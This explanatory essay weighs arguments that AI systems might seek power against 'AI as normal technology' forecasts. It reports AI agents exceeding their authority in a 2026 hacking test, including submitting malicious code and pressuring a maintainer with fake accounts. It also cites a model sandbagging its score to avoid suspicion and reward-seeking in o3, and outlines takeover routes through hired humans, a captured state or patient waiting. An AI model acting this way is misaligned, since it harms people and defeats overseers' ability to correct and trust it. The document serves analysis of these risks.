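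An AI system might try to take power because power helps with almost any aim. A system that stays switched on, has more computers and controls more money can do more to achieve its goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. OpenAI saw a simple version when it trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for staying out of sight.

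*Gaming the Robot Revolution* (Singer, 2009) lists four conditions for a machine takeover, one of which is a survival instinct or a will to power. Singer argued that armies would not want to build a survival instinct into robots, because they buy robots so that machines can be lost instead of soldiers. Carlsmith's account weakens this objection. On his account, nobody has to build the instinct in, because a system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off.

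Developers could unknowingly release a system that would later try to take over if it was very useful and behaved well in every test. It might behave well because it had learned that good behaviour would get it released, or because the tests never included the situation in which it would misbehave. A company that held such a system back could lose out to a competitor that released one.

People might still correct the problem in time. Carlsmith expects weak systems to misbehave first, in ways that people can catch, and calls these cases "warning shots". He argues that they may not be enough. Developers might train away only the symptom, so that a model learns to avoid lies that people detect rather than to avoid lying. More capable systems would also predict better what people will catch, so the warnings could become rarer even if nobody had solved the problem. Some developers might also carry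 on despite the warnings. He still thinks people could contain even some very damaging failures, which is why he gave the fifth premise less than an even chance.

### Whether an AI would want that much power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many aims but denies that an AI system would therefore try to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to care so little about people that it was willing to disempower all of them permanently. Misalignment alone does not imply this, since a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned without being dangerous.

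Carlsmith had answered a similar objection by arguing that people's restraint depends on their circumstances. Hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. For an AI far more capable than the people overseeing it, power might be about as easy to get as that cheque. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligent beings are not naturally ambitious, but a weaker one to the bank robbery example, because picking up the cheque harms nobody.

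A better reply is that the argument requires only that some systems seek power, whereas Thorstad mostly attacks the claim that a wide range of them would. If developers release a thousand different systems, one bad one could start trouble, but the other 999 could help people stop it. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether most systems have the same flaw at once. That is quite possible, since millions of copies of one model share the same training, and rival companies use similar methods.

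Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality too well to make the crude mistakes in the classic examples. In one, an AI told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When he put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Most documented cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal involve much simpler programs, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests.

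Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, roughly, most possible goals favour keeping options open and therefore avoiding shutdown. In a much simplified version, suppose a system can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and its goals rank the ten at random. Being switched off ranks first only one time in ten, so 90 per cent of possible goals favour staying on.

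Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a place that a system can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. Adding 90 Dreamland states to the original ten would, by the same reasoning, mean that 90 per cent of possible goals favour going there for ever. Unless developers really can make AI safe this easily, counting possible goals reveals very little about the goals that training will produce. The objection seems decisive against using the theorem as a forecast. It leaves Carlsmith's argument mostly intact, because that argument starts from how developers train models, not from a count of possible goals.

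"Disempowerment" is also ambiguous. Thorstad draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes between AI systems having illegitimate power over people, people losing the ability to build good lives, and people losing their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales argues that many forms of disempowerment would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. That matters for the last premise in the table, but less for whether a takeover has happened, because a country under the illegitimate rule of an AI has lost its government even if everyone in it lives comfortably.

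In a talk listed in MINT's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reassessed the traditional argument in light of these criticisms and concluded that there is "still cause for serious concern". The critics have shown that the usefulness of power alone doesn't establish that an AI would have a catastrophic motive. Researchers have to test models to find out whether training produces such a motive.

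### How models behaved in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents had access to the real internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

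iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer rejected the code and the institute found no real-world harm. The institute also said the test did not reflect how customers use Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

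A model might do such things because it believes nothing in the exercise is real. That could explain four other incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

The institute's count does not show whether Mythos 5 made the same mistake in the British test. If the model correctly identified its targets as real, that would weaken Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's answers, because a model might give the right moral judgement in conversation but fail to act on it when it has a task to finish.

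*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines where such behaviour might come from. During training, an automated grader scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers' wishes looks the same as one that does whatever pleases the grader. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

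| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when it thought honesty would score well. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also weaker on some other tasks. But the result suggests that ordinary training for ability can teach a model to follow its grader's preferences instead of its developers'. The effect was much stronger in a model trained to cheat on tests, whose behaviour moved 86 percentage points towards whatever the grader was said to prefer, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

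The danger depends on why a model tries to please its grader. If it treats a high score as an end in itself, it has no obvious reason to take over a country, though a very capable model might try to seize control of the scoring. If it is pleasing the grader to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining, it has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. Højmark and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish between these two motives.

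A sustained bid for power would take much more than either set of results has shown. The agents in the British test were trying to complete their assigned exercise, though by unauthorised means, and there is no sign that they had any aim beyond it. To take over a country, an AI system would have to keep the same aim across many tasks and many copies of itself for months or years. It would also have to collect money and computers, hide all this from its developers, and survive their attempts to switch it off.

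There is some evidence of an AI model concealing its behaviour within a single task. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on an early Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Concealing something once is far easier than keeping up a deception across thousands of conversations that developers can search. The 2026 evidence therefore gives much stronger support to the premise that developers release models with flawed aims than to the later premises about power-seeking on a huge scale.

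### Three ways to gain physical power

An AI system that wanted to take power could get people to act for it, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argued that AI systems would not need bodies, or even more intelligence than people have, if there were enough of them. By his estimate, the computers needed to train a human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies could earn or steal money and use it to hire people. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could also use promises, persuasion, blackmail and threats.

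An AI could easily hire people, since many already work for employers they have never met, but keeping a large plot secret would be hard. If each person who understood the plan had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, a plot with 100 such people would have a 63 per cent chance of being exposed that year. An AI could reduce the risk by splitting the work into innocent-looking jobs, so that a driver delivers a crate without knowing what it is for. That would work for buying equipment or renting a warehouse, but probably not for occupying a capital, because the soldiers would realise what they were doing.

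A second answer is that an AI could capture one state and build its robots there. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online forum post, describes a version that does not assume a vastly superhuman mind or microscopic machines. The AI takes control of a country through a human puppet, perhaps a politician it advises or the leader of a coup. It then uses the country's land, laws and army to protect factories where robots build more robots. Once the robots can do everything the AI needs, it attacks the rest of the world with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones.

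The post acknowledges several difficulties. Other countries would attack the factories if they found them, and an industry approaching the size of the world economy is very hard to hide. Putting it underground would rule out solar power. Rival AI systems might use the delay to capture countries of their own. The post's guess is that construction would take about a year. This looks far too short, because Binder expects energy output to take about four years to double even after full automation.

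The third answer is that an AI could wait. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might behave well long after its release because an open bid for power was not yet worth the risk. Meanwhile, companies and armies would go on automating factories, vehicles and weapons for their own reasons. Singer ended his article by asking why machines would need to plot when people already cannot do anything important without them. This route overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but here the AI plans to take power.

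Waiting avoids most of the risks of the other routes, but the AI may not have time. Developers replace their models often, and a successor might have different aims. Researchers might also discover the flaw in the AI's aims and train it away. An AI that expected to be replaced next year might therefore make a risky attempt now, which would be good for people because an early attempt is more likely to fail.

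| Route | Robots needed at the start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paying, persuading or deceiving people | None | Helpers can refuse, talk or be arrested |
| Capturing one state and building robots there | Few | Other countries may notice and attack |
| Waiting for people to hand over robots and factories | None, because people build them | Developers may replace or correct the AI first |

AI systems could add to any of these by taking over machines already in use, but today's robots are too few and too weak to hold a country.

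### Why power plants and chip factories matter

An AI could rule people while leaving them in their jobs, but before removing them it would need machines to do the work that keeps its computers running. Data centres need constant electricity, and power stations need fuel, repairs and people to deal with faults. Without workers, a large grid would probably start to fail within hours or days. Solar panels and batteries could keep some sites running for longer, until something broke that no machine could fix.

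Computer chips wear out much more slowly. Suppose an AI starts with a million chips and needs at least 100,000 to keep functioning. If it loses 10 per cent of them a year, it has about 22 years to learn to make new ones. If it loses 30 per cent a year, it has about six and a half. The AI would therefore need to secure electricity first, but making chips would be harder. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and depends on extremely pure chemicals and specialised machines from suppliers around the world, who have suppliers of their own.

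An AI with no robots could conceivably kill a great many people, but it would itself soon stop working. That would deter any system with a long-term aim, but not one that had no interest in what happened afterwards or one that wrongly believed its robots were ready.

This dependence also gives people a way to resist, since they can cut the power. But doing so would also disrupt hospitals, banks and water companies if they rely on the same data centres, and an AI with copies in many countries would survive a shutdown in one of them. Singer's 2009 conditions included robots that could fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help, which robots in 2026 are still a long way from doing.

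### How a takeover happens in AI 2027

The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In 2027 its staff find evidence that their latest system, Agent-4, is misaligned. The company must decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only months behind, and the story splits into two endings.

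In the ending where the company carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor is so useful that the government comes to rely on its advice. It encourages the United States and China to build robots quickly, in special zones with few regulations, by pointing to the danger each country poses to the other. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace deal that secretly serves their own interests. In 2030, when robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. In the other ending, the company slows down and builds safer systems, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

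In this scenario, the AI relies on persuasion and attacks only once it can do without human workers. It doesn't have to fight for factories, because governments build them out of fear of each other. This is more believable than a sudden robot uprising. The weakest part is how quickly the robot economy becomes self-sufficient, in about two years. The scenario also requires the AI systems to hide their real aims from everyone throughout, including other AI systems that people might use to check on them.

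The authors have mostly revised the dates. In December 2025 they published a new model that predicted the full automation of programming about three years later than their previous one, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In spring 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier, and Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Neither change affects how the takeover works. A delay would give people more time to detect a misaligned system, but would also give companies more time to build robots.

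### Whether AI could kill everyone

Researchers at RAND tried to test whether an AI could cause human extinction, the most extreme outcome, leaving aside whether it would attempt to. Vermeer (2025), who also worked on RAND's warning about hijacked robots, described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample.

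They concluded that an AI probably could not kill everyone with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. They considered disease a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. But the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. The AI would then still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.

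The third method was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the Earth uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of some industrial gases would, because they trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The world makes a greater mass of plastic than that each year. An AI would have to have the gases produced without inspectors noticing, or stop the inspectors from acting if they did.

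Vermeer says that none of this could happen by accident and that each method would be immensely difficult, though not impossible. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant weapons or factories, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed to complete the extinction. That last requirement raises the problem of power plants and chip factories again, and makes robots close to essential for extinction even though the weapons might not need them.

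The study usefully corrects the idea that a clever enough program could easily wipe out humanity. However, it considered only three methods, and a much more capable AI might find others. It also examined extinction, which is much harder to achieve than a takeover, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940 the German air force bombed Rotterdam and killed roughly a thousand people. The Dutch army surrendered within a day, although the country had about nine million people. An AI that had gained control in some similar way could decide later what to do with people.

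Germany already had soldiers in the Netherlands when it bombed Rotterdam, and it then governed largely through Dutch officials who stayed in their jobs. An AI without robots would have no troops of its own, so it would need people to enforce its orders and run the government. Police and civil servants might do this, since they often obey whoever seems to be in charge, especially if they believe that their orders come from a person. But they could also stop obeying, as soldiers have done in many failed coups, and the AI could not replace them until it had machines that could do their work.

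## What more modest forecasts of AI harm predict

Many researchers expect AI to make people lose jobs and money and to harm some people's mental health, but they expect states to remain intact and humans to stay in control. They can still consider AI powerful, and the best-known version of this view compares it to electricity.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term includes technologies that transform society. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that shapes its own future. They expect the transformation to take decades and present this as the median outcome, without giving probabilities.

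An advance in AI takes decades to have its full effect because it has to pass through several stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk use software as an example. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals making simple apps are the early adopters.

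Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mainly speeds up the first. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the current example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

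Narayanan and Kapoor's separate argument about safety is that organisations can control AI by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the permissions it needs. Banks use similar controls on their staff without first making sure that every employee is honest. They also argue that an AI system would have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then.

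That is a good answer to the risk from clumsy AI systems, but a much weaker one to Carlsmith's worry about a system that behaves well in order to be trusted. Such a system would pass every test in the minor jobs, and the controls would then have to work against an AI that was looking for ways around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the five assumptions behind the catastrophic scenarios differently depending on who is seeking power:

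| Assumption | AI systems seek power | People misuse AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | They expect much better AI, but no superintelligence that can overcome every obstacle | They accept it for many tasks, including finding software flaws |
| Access | They reject it, because organisations can limit what an AI system is allowed to do | They accept it, because freely available models are only months behind the best |
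| Motive | They accept that AI may be misaligned, but think control can work anyway | They accept it |
| Physical reach | They expect it to grow slowly, as organisations adopt AI | They doubt it for biological attacks, which need materials, equipment and practical skill |
| Weak defence | They reject it | They reject it only if governments invest in defences |

### The main replies

The last entry in the table matters most for the near future. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly, but thought its security risks might justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption offers no protection against these risks, because criminals can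 use AI to attack companies without first having to reorganise a business around it.

They rely instead on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best precedent is software that automatically searches for security flaws. For years it has been far better at this than unaided people, and anyone can download it, yet it has mostly helped defenders. They admit that the early internet had a period when teenagers could knock major websites offline. The wave of attacks in autumn 2026 looks like another such period. The NCSC's view is that good practice would stop nearly all of those attacks, which supports the case for resilience.

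Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast that states will cope with misuse depends on governments building resilience. But they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, and say it struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate agencies.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, disagrees on a more basic point. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will make any calculation of AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better-designed AI still has to wait for experiments, customers and regulators. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does start improving itself in this way.

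*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may not remain gradual even if they arrive gradually at first. Slow adoption in 2026 is therefore poor evidence about 2035, even if it is decent evidence about 2027.

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both expected AI to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn and work independently at least as well as top people at virtually everything. Both accepted that the normal-technology view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that current AI should not control critical systems.

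### How the position changed in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan now pay much more attention to self-improvement. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless a break such as self-improvement occurs. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its agenda.

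In early tests, Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a growing gap between how well AI does this kind of work and how well it does tasks with answers that are easy to check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits that pattern, since a computer could verify every step. But a lot of AI research also produces a score that a computer can check, such as how fast a model learns, so the gap may not hold back self-improvement for long.

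Evidence from inside the AI companies is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. The October report matches what the normal view predicts, but Kavukcuoglu's statement is a reason to keep checking that prediction.

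### How widely businesses use AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent.

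These figures support the idea that adoption is slow, but spending on AI suggests it is faster. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. One company's sales would be unlikely to rise twelvefold if businesses barely used its product. One explanation is that a minority of firms, many of them in software, use AI very heavily. McKinsey's measure would miss this, because a firm whose gain from AI grew from 1 to 10 per cent of profit would count once in each year.

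Saving time on one task can also just move the delay to another. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. AI had made it easier to come up with ideas, but people still had to run the experiments. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

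The reliability of AI agents is another bottleneck. A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that handles 95 per cent of invoices correctly is accurate, but if nobody can predict which ones it will get wrong, a person still has to check them all.

### How much AI could add to productivity

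The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would take over or assist by the average cost saving on each. About 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy looked exposed to AI, and he assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average saving of about 14.4 per cent of total costs,

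0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

so productivity would rise by about 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year.

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's method to other published figures. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that widespread adoption could add almost 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade.

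Acemoglu's inputs now look too low, because they date from before AI agents could finish long software tasks and his 23 per cent figure came from a study of computer vision. But tripling the share of tasks and doubling the cost saving would still raise productivity by only about 4 per cent over ten years. A much larger effect would require AI to take over most work or speed up research, and his formula was not built to capture either.

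National figures showed little sign of a boom by spring 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan report Thompson's finding that economic growth had so far been about average. This fits the low estimates but does not rule out the high ones, which assume that most firms have already adopted AI.

### Jobs and wages, especially for young workers

Thompson also found that American unemployment was below 5 per cent, and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Losses in small groups may not show up in those averages, and the worrying evidence concerns people starting their careers.

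*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Wages changed little, so firms seemed to be adjusting by hiring fewer beginners. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to replace people's work instead of assisting it.

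In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 exposed occupations, to official records. They ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 per cent. Both studies could be right, since the Danish one mostly covers people who already had jobs, and a firm can stop recruiting juniors without changing its current employees' pay.

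The Stanford study compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies cannot easily explain its result. But firms may have hired too many juniors in these particular occupations during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake, which is harder to rule out.

A loss of this size would barely affect the unemployment rate. If 22- to 25-year-olds make up 8 per cent of workers and a fifth of them are in the most exposed jobs, a 13 per cent fall in employment among that fifth is about 0.2 per cent of all jobs. This would hurt those young people but would not threaten a state's revenue. It resembles the start of Drago and Laine's "pyramid replacement", though. If the later layoffs they predicted followed, employment would also fall among older workers in the same occupations.

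### Fraud and harm from companion chatbots

AI makes fraud worse mainly by making it cheaper. Suppose one person in 1,000 falls for a scam and loses $500. If contacting each person costs a dollar in wages, the criminal spends $1,000 to steal $500. If AI cuts that cost to ten cents, the same scam makes a profit of $400. Criminals can then profit from targeting people who were previously too poor or too cautious to be worth contacting. AI also makes some scams more convincing. In 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of colleagues.

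The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, a rise of 32 per cent a year. At that rate, losses would have reached about $16.2 billion in 2024. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime that year, which is in line with that path, but its total covers every kind of online crime and does not show how much of the increase came from AI.

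Far fewer people expected harm from companion chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's flattery seems to reinforce a user's delusions, surprised most observers. They had discussed chatbots and mental health in an earlier book, but the general problem was easier to predict than the form it took.

Even rare problems affect many people when a system has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and some may have got help, so the figure measures how many people were at risk rather than how many ChatGPT harmed.

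Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion, as 404 Media reported in November 2026. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. About 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

Courts and competitors have already punished one company, Character.AI. The companion service, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it, according to Futurism. Under the normal view, society would deal with harm in roughly this way, through existing law and after people have been hurt. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic controls does not apply to laws on harms that are already happening.

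### How well past forecasts have done

Several alarming forecasts have not come true on time. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Newport assumed in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that they had not. Agents now do a large share of programming at AI companies, so Altman was more early than wrong. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived by September 2025.

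Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. That period runs to 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast false, but job losses and unemployment are still far below those levels.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred. According to a commenter on the blog Second Thoughts, its authors judged that overall progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they predicted. The speed-up in AI research, which drives their scenario, was only 17 per cent of what they had expected by then.

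Some modest predictions have also turned out wrong. The joint statement of November 2025 included a shared expectation that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported. The prediction has therefore failed, at least for mathematics, more than two years early.

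Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In a separate comparison, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with about 20 points a year and a half earlier. The prediction still holds as worded, but the human advantage has almost disappeared.

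Their scepticism about ChatGPT's growth has held up less well. In 2025 they noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months but had apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. By September 2026, OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users. They were more persuasive in arguing that people can have access to AI without using it well. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day.

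People who expected rapid change have predicted what AI can do better than the modest forecasters have, but they have been worse at predicting what society does with it. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* eerily accurate. They also say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded this.

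This record is weaker evidence about catastrophes. If a disaster had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, ten years would pass without one about 82 per cent of the time. Someone who predicted each year that it would not happen would probably be right all ten times, even though the risk was real.

### Whether ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe

Modest harms might add up to serious harm if there were enough of them. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that frequent AI accidents may become a permanent feature of life. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means they spread before anyone can step in. AI agents add to both because they behave unpredictably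 and act fast inside systems that were already complicated.

Jackson's examples include agents that leaked sensitive data or wiped a company's code. In a Deloitte survey he cites, only one in five firms already using AI had mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents. Each accident would be far smaller than a national catastrophe, but together they could cancel out the benefits of AI. Acemoglu's gain of 0.66 per cent would be worth about $200 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion, and 20,000 incidents a year at $10 million each would offset it.

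A country that is slower to adopt AI could therefore end up ahead. Suppose the leader gains 100 a year from AI and loses 60 to accidents, while a rival starts two years later, gains the same and loses only 30. The rival's total overtakes the leader's four years and eight months after the leader starts. Jackson concludes that resilience is a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure. In his worse futures, where accidents spread through infrastructure and labour markets, some states' survival could depend on resilience.

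Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that AI causes several distinct harms, that these interact so that together they are much worse than their sum, and that the result is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The harms he lists include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents and falling wages.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes a world much like the one Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which no single group dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system has unlimited ambitions. If his argument works, ruling out AI takeover does not rule out catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating disruptions is similar. But Bales claims only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately focuses on cases in which AI helps attackers more than defenders.

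A simple model shows why the strength of the interactions matters so much. Suppose there are five harms, each of size 1 on its own, and each unit of one harm adds an amount a to every other. The total is then

H = 5 / (1 − 4a)

If the harms don't interact, the total is 5. If a is 0.1, the total is about 8.3, and if a is 0.2, it is 25. At 0.25, the harms add to one another and the total grows without limit. Halving a from 0.2 to 0.1 would cut the total by two-thirds without preventing any of the original harms. This is a strong argument for measures that stop one problem from causing the next, such as ensuring that hospitals can work without their computers.

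The interactions could also be weak or even beneficial. People who have learned to distrust unexpected phone calls may be harder to defraud and harder to mislead with propaganda. Layoffs could lead to a stronger welfare system, which would cushion later shocks.

Researchers could test whether AI harms reinforce each other by comparing similar regions. If trust in government fell by 2 points where fraud surged, by 3 where AI cost many people their jobs and by 9 where both happened, the extra 4 points would suggest that the harms reinforced each other. The researchers would have to check that the worst-hit regions were not already in decline. Slower recovery would be another sign, for instance if towns with high unemployment took longer than others to restore services after similar cyberattacks. For state destabilisation, the most relevant figures are tax collection, court backlogs and police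 response times. If these all worsened after separate AI-related shocks and did not recover between shocks, that would be evidence against the modest forecasts, even if no AI system had ever sought power.

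## How likely experts and forecasters judge each outcome

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from about 0.01 per cent to 25 per cent or more. The range is wide largely because researchers have asked different people about different events over different periods. None of the best-known estimates is for a coup, a collapsed state or a robot takeover.

### The 2026 Delphi study

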